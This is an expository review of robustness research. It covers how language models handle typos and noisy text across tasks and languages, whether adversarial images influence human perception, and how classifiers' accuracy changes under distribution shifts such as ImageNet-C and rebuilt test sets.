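In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put errors in 10% of the words in several kinds of question, with one error per affected word. The table shows accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. The open models answered 1,000 questions per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 100.

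| Model | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 88% | 77% | 87% | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 89% | 70% | 86% | 96% | 87% | 73% |

Part of the loss on GSM8K comes from typing errors that changed the problem itself, as when swapping the digits of 15 gives 51. Zhu and colleagues looked at problems that the open models had solved before the swaps. The models got 77% of these wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it hit only other words. The 33% figure is still high, and it is better evidence of fragility to misspellings.

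Zhao and colleagues left numbers unchanged and also found that typing errors hurt mathematics more than classification. The accuracy of tuned Gemma models on mathematics problems fell from about 48% to 33% when 40% of words had errors. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen models lost almost no accuracy when 10% of words had errors. A classifier can often rely on a few intact words, but misunderstanding one word may make a mathematics problem unsolvable.

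Extended reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 more resistant to typing errors. Averaged over four tasks, wrong-key errors lowered its accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, but this conclusion needs a larger test because, with only 400 questions in total, the 5.7-point gap between the two noisy scores is about twice its standard error. GPT-5.4 is the newest OpenAI model in these studies, and the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

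### Irrelevant words and sentences

Extra words did much less harm than misspelled ones. When Zhu and colleagues inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 84.5% to 84.0%. In a separate test on 500 problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 69.4% without neutral padding and 66.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Irrelevant sentences can be more distracting because they resemble part of the problem. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues created a version of GSM8K with such sentences. Zhu and colleagues used these problems to test whether the location of a misspelling matters. Misspellings in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while misspellings in an irrelevant passage of the same length lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Both versions contained the irrelevant sentence, so the comparison does not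 measure how much the sentence itself distracts current models.

### How a misspelling changes the word pieces

Most language models still process text as subword pieces called tokens, which misspellings break up. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared five methods of splitting text and found that, at the same nominal noise level, character changes altered the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as whole-word changes.

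In Peters and Martins' experiments, keyboard errors raised the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. OPUS split words the most, which fits its poor results. GPT-3.5 and NLLB ended up with almost the same number of tokens per word, but their slopes for wrong keys from English to French were −8.17 and −25.07, so something other than the splitting must account for that difference.

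Zhu and colleagues found that splitting was a better predictor of errors than the added length. Among 4,160 questions that open models had answered correctly on clean text, a one-standard-deviation increase in splitting nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer.

The misspelled tokens also received a disproportionate share of attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others. Giving the models the attention pattern from the clean text, while leaving the misspelled tokens in place, lowered their accuracy on GSM8K further. Restoring both the attention pattern and the tokens' vectors recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models. The models therefore seem to use the misspelled tokens to infer the intended word, so ignoring those tokens does not solve the problem.

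Splitting words into more tokens does not always cause errors. In a test of Llama-3.3-70B on 100 GSM8K problems, mistakes typical of scanned text split words more than swaps did, but they lowered accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. Zhu and colleagues argue that scanning mistakes produce more familiar tokens. Swaps can also change numbers, which might explain some of the difference.

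### Models that work with bytes

A model can read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of subword tokens. An unaccented English letter is one byte, so "wodnerful" differs from "wonderful" only in the order of two bytes. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps by training 14 models, each with about a billion parameters, that differed only in how they split text. The table shows the share of accuracy that some of these models lost on altered questions. The noise columns include typing errors, scanning errors and misplaced spaces.

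| Method of splitting text | English noise | Noise in four other languages | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 21% | 24% |

Reading text as bytes made the model slightly more robust to typing errors, mainly in languages other than English. TokenMonster, a subword method with an English-only vocabulary, did better overall, perhaps because it splits the same word more consistently. However, its model was less accurate on unaltered questions. The byte model was trained on much less text, because all models were trained on the same number of tokens, but Altıntaş and colleagues report that additional tests ruled out the amount of text as the reason for differences in robustness.

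They conclude that how text is split matters more than model size, since models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% on average. But they say noise is the exception, so the conclusion is weakest for typing errors. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports that converting existing subword models to byte-level models helped them withstand character noise, although a second stage of training removed some of the benefit.

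### Scrambled words

Scrambling the inner letters of an English word rarely makes it ambiguous. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* examined the 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Only 1,372 of them, or about 0.12%, match another word when the order of the inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do.

Context is usually enough to tell even these words apart. BERT, an older language model, chose the right candidate 96.6% of the time when tested on 2.55 million sentences with such a word hidden. The rest of each sentence was intact, so the test measures how much information the context contains rather than how well a model handles fully scrambled text. Still, the result helps explain how a system that ignores letter order, such as the meanChar system of 2018, can work at all.

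### Other languages and keyboards

English results can understate the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, errors in 10% of words lowered the average score of Gemma models by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, while the English score rose by 2.0%. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in the individual letters of Korean syllables consistently lowered the accuracy of the large models Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did.

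The losses are small for French. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard errors, and left numbers unchanged. The higher of two intensities changed 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for the other edits. At that intensity, six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points of accuracy. Keyboard errors alone lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. When an answer changed from right to wrong, the model had usually given its two leading options similar probabilities.

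In Japanese, a single typing error can turn a whole word into a meaningless string, because many users type in Roman letters that software converts to Japanese characters. This can happen when someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation). Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated this process on 384 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy across 11 models fell from 60.9% to 56.2% with swapped keystrokes and to 54.2% with wrong ones. Choosing the wrong word with the same pronunciation lowered it only to 60.5%, probably because the rest of the question was usually enough to find the answer.

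### Correcting the text or training on errors

Correcting the source text helps weak systems most. In Peters and Martins' English-to-French translation tests, a neural spelling corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points when at least half of the words had errors, but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score. On the Reddit posts, both correctors lowered every system's score by at least one point, because the posts contained few misspellings and the correctors introduced new errors.

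Correcting the text first also gives mixed results for language models. Yu and colleagues recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points on the more heavily altered French questions with a rule-based checker. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost on BoolQ because of wrong keys, but made the results with swaps worse. Asking the model to repair the text first reduced its BoolQ accuracy from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

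Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) tested training on noisy text in *Beyond Clean Text*, using Bangla news. Models had to find the words that report an event and classify the event by type. The noisy texts were written articles with simulated spelling errors in 10% to 40% of words, and automatic transcripts of television news. BanglaBERT and XLM-R are older models that label each word, while Llama generates its answer as text. The scores are F1, which penalizes both missed events and false alarms, averaged over event types.

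| Model | Training text | Clean articles | Speech transcripts | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large | Clean | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| BanglaBERT Large | Clean and transcripts | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| XLM-R Large | Clean | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| XLM-R Large | Clean and transcripts | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean and transcripts | 65.0 | 66.4 | 61.6 |

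Llama's score fell the least under noise, but XLM-R still scored higher on misspelled text. For the two older models, training on transcripts largely removed the loss on transcripts but barely helped with spelling errors. Similarly, in 2018, training on one kind of noise mainly protected against that kind. Llama's score on misspelled text rose by 7 points after the training, but its score on clean text rose by about as much, so the training made it better at the task rather than less sensitive to misspellings.

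### Patients' messages

Average accuracy can hide differences between groups of writers. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studied how typing errors, informal wording and other clinically irrelevant features of patients' messages affect the treatment advice that language models give. According to MIT News, these changes were more likely to alter the advice for female patients, so the models wrongly advised a higher percentage of women not to seek medical care, as judged by human doctors.

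## Whether adversarial images also mislead people (Elsayed and colleagues, 2018)

Adversarial changes to images affect people, though usually far less than they affect neural networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reported the first thorough test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Adversarial examples made to mislead one network often mislead others, so the researchers asked whether they also mislead people.

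Because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, the researchers attacked networks instead and took three steps to make the attacks more likely to transfer to people. They attacked many networks at once, imitated the blur of the human eye, and gave viewers very little time to look at each image.

### How the images were made

The pictures came from ImageNet and formed three groups of two classes each: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each picture x, the attack looked for a change that would make ten networks assign it to the other class in its group. It combined the networks' probabilities for a class y through their geometric mean:

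P(y | x) ∝ (P₁(y | x) × P₂(y | x) × … × P₁₀(y | x))^(1/10).

The attack worked much like projected gradient descent, changing pixel values in steps of 2 brightness levels, up to a maximum change of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. The researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so people cannot see a change that relies on fine detail near the edge of a picture. The researchers therefore blurred each picture more strongly towards its edges in a layer placed before the networks, using measurements of macaque vision. The adversarial images also fooled two networks that had not been used to create them, with success rates between 57% and 89%.

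### What the 38 viewers did

Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen. A picture then appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten random high-contrast patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each to mask the picture. The viewer pressed one of two buttons to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Each of the 38 viewers completed between 140 and 950 trials.

At this speed people make mistakes even on clean pictures, so a small influence can show up as a change in accuracy. The short time also limits the brain's use of feedback connections, which the attacked networks did not have.

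The experiment had four conditions.

| Condition | Picture | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unaltered apart from a reduced brightness range | Measures how often people err at this speed |
| Adversarial | Altered towards the other class, budget 32 | Tests whether the change causes more errors |
| Flipped | The same change, turned upside down before it is added | Tests whether any change of that size and texture would do as much harm |
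| False | A picture of something else, altered towards one of the two classes, budget 40 | Tests whether the change draws people to a particular class |

Flipping the adversarial change upside down keeps its strength and texture but destroys its alignment with the picture. The flipped changes altered the two test networks' answers on at most 1.5% of images. If people did worse with the adversarial change than with the flipped one, a general loss of picture quality could not explain it.

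The flipped condition doesn't rule out that people do worse simply because the adversarial change hides something useful. The change might cover a dog's ears, for example, while its flipped version covers the grass. The false trials address this. A viewer might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog". Each class was the target in half of these pictures, so if the change had no influence, people would choose the targeted class 50% of the time.

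### Small effects in the predicted direction

In the false trials, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was largest for spiders and snakes and smallest for vegetables. The effect was clear when people answered quickly but not statistically significant among their slowest answers.

In the other conditions, most people were less accurate on adversarial pictures.

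| Group | Viewers | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with flipped changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The count of 22 in 35 is weak evidence on its own, since 35 coin tosses give at least 22 heads about 9% of the time. The averages over all trials are more convincing. The difference between adversarial and flipped changes had a p-value below 0.001 for pets and for vegetables, and a p-value of 0.05 for spiders and snakes.

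Several of the same researchers contributed to a later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). It reports that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with adversarial changes than with flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The test appears to treat 91 combinations of viewer and picture group as independent, although they came from 38 people, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

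Networks lost far more accuracy than people did on the same pictures. The two test networks in the 2018 experiment classified 85% to 95% of the pictures correctly when the adversarial changes were flipped, and 6% to 17% when they were not.

### Whether the pictures had changed class

An adversarial example has to cause a mistake, so there must be a right answer. Elsayed and colleagues used the label that people had given the original picture. They argue that their changes were too small to change the right answer, because viewers with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. Their evidence for this was mostly informal. They invited readers to look at the examples and asked 13 participants by email about a spider image that people had often mistaken for a snake when they saw it briefly.

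Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog task with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with adversarial changes and 8.9% when those changes were flipped. Most viewers therefore still classified most pictures correctly, but unlimited time did not remove the effect. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may have come from changes that hid useful parts of the picture.

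A budget of 32/255 is four times the 8/255 common in tests of networks. Elsayed and colleagues chose a visible change to improve the chance of an effect, though they suspected a smaller one might be enough. In an informal example, a budget of 8/255 made an image of a cat that already looked rather like a dog look even more like one.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, argues that changes of 8/255 can alter what people see. The note mainly concerns a faulty test of a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a network and several image resolutions. The test let changes build up to as much as 160/255. When Fort kept the attack within 8/255, some of the successful images also looked different to people. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly mistook an altered house for a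 road and an altered sea for a mountain.

Two images and the opinions of a lecture audience are weak evidence, and the short list of classes may have contributed to the result. The argument still matters for robust accuracy, because if the altered image of a house does look like a road, a network that labels it "road" is arguably correct, but the label is counted as a mistake.

### Guessing the network's answer

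Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* whether people can anticipate a network's mistakes. In most of their eight experiments, people looked at images that a network had labelled strangely and guessed the label. Some images were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others resembled television static. The remaining experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures, such as an orange that a network labelled a power drill. Unlike the 2018 images, none of these were designed with human vision in mind.

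Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average person matched the network.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
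| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, guess the network's label | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 choices | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, 2 choices | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
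| Objects with misleading textures, 2 choices | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first column of percentages exaggerates the agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing would match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. The calculation also included half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half of the images or more.

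Agreement was still above chance in every experiment. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were guessing from colours and simple shapes. They tested this by offering four labels for each of ten abstract patterns, so chance agreement was 25%. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the other labels also suited the pattern's visible features. For example, one pattern that a network had labelled "volcano" contained a bright orange curve, and the other labels offered were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

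The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so a low human score is partly a result of the design. But the network had assigned its labels with more than 99% confidence when all 1,000 ImageNet labels were available, including the competing ones. A colour or curve that only narrowed the options for people was enough for the network to assign a single label with high confidence.

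Agreement also depended heavily on which images were used. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static images to fool two networks, and people matched those networks only at chance. In another experiment, they used images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. When the competing labels were well chosen, people picked the networks' label less often than chance. Transfer between networks is therefore a poor guide to whether an image will influence people.

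Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to choose a label, so it cannot express this difference, and neither can a person who must press one of two buttons. A forced choice can therefore reveal a resemblance that would mislead nobody in everyday life. This also applies to the false trials in the 2018 study, where nobody could answer "aeroplane".

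### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, with no time limit. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used different pairs:

- Two versions of a picture of the named class, one altered to look more like that class to networks and one altered to look less like it. People might have to say which of two cats was more cat-like.
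- A picture altered towards a different class, and the same picture with that change mirrored left to right.
- A picture altered towards one wrong class, such as "cat", and the same picture altered towards another, such as "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one.

Across the four budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The third experiment is the most informative because people's choices depended on the class in the question. A change that only sharpened or damaged the picture could not explain this, although it might have attracted people in the first two experiments.

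Even the smallest budget had a slight but reliable effect on how people compared nearly identical pictures. In the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time with a budget of 2, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not helped to make the images. In a separate test where people classified single pictures, they made few errors even with a budget of 16.

Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that imitating the eye's blur was important for transfer to people, but Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong benefit from it. The type of network mattered more. When people compared images made with transformers and with convolutional networks, they more often chose the transformers' images as closer to the target class. The changes transformers produced followed the edges of objects more closely, which fits the idea that people rely on shape.

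### Images made with adversarially trained networks

Changes made with adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions of it. They showed 119 people the results for 200 milliseconds each, without a mask, and asked them to choose among nine classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

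The largest changes in the main comparison had a Euclidean length of 30. When these were made using the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same length made using the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, with the change limited to the same length, did not work either.

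A length of 30 is large for an adversarial attack. If it is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of these pictures, each value changes by about 20 brightness levels. According to the project's website, Gaziv and colleagues consider lengths of up to 3 typical in studies of attacks, while two natural photographs are about 130 apart. But random changes of up to about 30 hardly affect people's recognition of objects. People, like networks, can therefore be robust to random noise but sensitive to a chosen change of the same size.

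The changes had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected a separately trained network of the same kind. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing cannot explain the result.

It is less clear that these people were mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues defended their labels as what viewers with unlimited time would see. Gaziv and colleagues did not test viewing times beyond 800 milliseconds, but if most people would still see the new animal with unlimited time, the picture has changed class by that standard. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment is therefore strong evidence that a modest change to an image can alter what people see, but weaker evidence that it can make them misidentify the image.

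A likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of network is that an attack on an ordinary network can change only non-robust features, while an attack on a robust network has to change features that people are more likely to use.

Recordings from monkeys support shared sensitivities. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a network to design nearly invisible changes to pictures that would raise the activity of chosen sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. One site produced 54 to 294 electrical spikes a second in response to ordinary pictures and averaged 514 in response to the altered ones, while neighbouring sites changed little. The network generally predicted larger effects than the researchers measured. The study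 recorded neural activity and did not establish what the monkeys thought the pictures showed.

### Images that divide robust classifiers

If robust networks and people are sensitive to some of the same changes, they might also divide images into classes in the same way. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with controversial stimuli, images designed to make two models disagree. They used the four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers whose robust accuracies are given earlier: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

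They made each image as follows:

1. They picked two of the classifiers and gave each a different target from a list of eight classes, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. An image generator trained on ImageNet produced candidate pictures.
3. A search algorithm adjusted the generator's input so that each classifier gave a high probability to its own target.
4. They repeated the search from several starting points and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement.

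There were three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in total. Using a generator kept the images looking like objects. In earlier work, Tal Golan and colleagues (2020) altered pixels directly, and people often could not recognise the images that two robust models classified differently.

Sixty people then chose between the two target classes with no time limit, and ten of them judged each image. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other nine people matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did not match people's choices more often on images where all ten people agreed, or on choices that people marked as certain.

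The average of about 50% follows from the design. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. The design did not determine how the matches would divide among the four classifiers. If one classifier's boundaries had been close to people's, it would have matched their choices far more often, and the others less often. In simulations where people's choices were based on one classifier's outputs, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them. In the real data, no classifier matched people's choices much more often than the others did.

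Classifiers that the search had not targeted give a fairer measure of ordinary disagreement with people. Each of the same four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made with the other three, and 17 further robust classifiers averaged 67.3% over all the images. These rates are well above chance but below the 81.3% agreement between two people who judged the same image. Among the 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree significantly more with people.

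### Shared sensitivities and different boundaries

The results of Gaziv and colleagues and of Reznik and colleagues are compatible, because two observers can respond to the same features but weigh them differently. Suppose a picture has two features, a and b, that both suggest a lion. A person sees a lion when 3a + b reaches 2, and a classifier labels the picture "lion" when a + 3b reaches 2.

| Picture | a | b | Person's score | Classifier's score |
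|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Small change | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.52 | 2.0 |
| Larger change | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Controversial image | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

An attack on the classifier raises b three times as much as a, because that is the most efficient way to raise the classifier's score. A small change in this direction is enough to make the classifier label the picture a lion, and a change about 1.7 times as large makes the person see a lion too, which resembles what Gaziv and colleagues found. But a researcher searching for disagreement can look for pictures with a high a and a low b, which the person sees as a lion but the classifier does not label as one. Reznik and colleagues searched for disagreement between classifiers, but their images showed that people and classifiers also differ.

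Adversarial training doesn't remove such differences, because it directly constrains the boundaries only within a small distance of each training image. Reznik and colleagues did not restrict their images to that distance, so their results do not contradict the classifiers' measured robustness. They tested only classifiers trained for one perturbation budget, 4/255 under the maximum norm, and other kinds of robustness might bring networks closer to people.

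People also differ in where they draw the boundaries between categories. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated nearly 20,000 images of handwritten digits that were ambiguous to networks or that different networks classified differently, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. They analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people. For roughly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits, although people often strongly favoured one of them.

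Before training on people's answers, one network's uncertainty about an image was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about it, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Training on the group's answers raised the correlation to 0.74. Further training on one person's answers improved the prediction of that person's choices by about 5 percentage points on average, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. A network trained on people's judgments can therefore learn much of where they draw their boundaries, including some of what is particular to one person.

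## What comparisons of many models on shifted test sets show

Testing many models on the same shifted data can reveal patterns that testing one or two would miss. Nearly all image classifiers are less accurate on shifted images than on ordinary test images, but a model's accuracy on the ordinary images often closely predicts its accuracy on the shifted ones. Under some shifts this relation does not hold, and in a few cases it reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on ordinary images tend to have lower accuracy on shifted ones.

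### Corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, long the standard test of how well classifiers handle corrupted images. A program applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Networks should not be trained on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well they handle unfamiliar ones.

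Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A network's corruption error for fog, for example, is the sum of its error rates at the five severities divided by the sum of AlexNet's. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from its error rate at each severity.

Suppose a network has error rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% in fog and 24% on clean images. AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in fog and 44% on clean images. The network's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. Its relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error rate from each fog error rate, is 130/130, or 100%. Fog adds as many errors for the network as for AlexNet, so the network does better in fog only because it makes fewer errors on clean images.

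From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell by 45%, from 43.5% to 23.9%. The average corruption error fell by only 23%, from 100% to 76.7%, and the relative corruption error, which measures how much corruption raises a model's error above its clean error, did not improve.

### A rebuilt test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took the images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

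The table shows some of their results. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the loss on a different scale, explained below.

| Model | Original test | New test | Points lost | Loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
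| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that models suffered such losses because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level. A difference in image selection that they had tried hard to avoid therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years. Chance cannot explain the losses, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. Years of tuning to the old test images are also an unlikely explanation, because later models should then have lost more than earlier ones. They generally lost less, and the ranking of models hardly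 changed.

### Accuracy on the line

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues summarised the relation as a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

For ResNet-152, this gives 66.7%, close to the true 67.0%. But it gives 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%, and a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18% on the original test.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using Φ⁻¹, the function from randomised smoothing, to convert each accuracy into standard deviations on the normal curve. On this scale, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The last column of the table shows that the loss in accuracy, measured this way, is nearly the same for all the CIFAR-10 models and varies little among the ImageNet models. A constant loss of 0.45 lowers an accuracy of 97.7% to 93.9%, but one of 84.1% to 70.9%, which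 is why better models lose fewer percentage points.

Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models. A straight line relating rescaled original accuracy to rescaled shifted accuracy explained at least 99.5% of the variation in shifted accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Learning theory does not predict this regularity, since its bounds allow shifted accuracy to vary widely.

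### Effective robustness

If better models do better on shifted data anyway, a method that raises shifted accuracy may only have produced a better model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy would have. They fitted β on a transformed scale much like the one above, but the straight line for ImageNet is close enough for an example.

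| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% | +3.4 points |
| B | 85.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 0 |
| C | 70.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% | +2.5 points |

Model B has the highest shifted accuracy but no effective robustness. If a developer made C by applying a robustness method to B, the method raised effective robustness but lowered shifted accuracy by 14.2 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and a useful method should improve both kinds of robustness.

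"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods for improving robustness had little or no effect on unaltered photographs from new sources, even if they helped with artificial corruptions. The paper defines effective robustness as accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test set would predict. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one test of neighbouring video frames, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

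Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On shifts between datasets, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. More data did not always help, since a network trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points.

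### Where the line breaks

Tissue images from a new hospital are a clear exception. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in the Camelyon17 collection, where hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, and training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced it but did not eliminate it.

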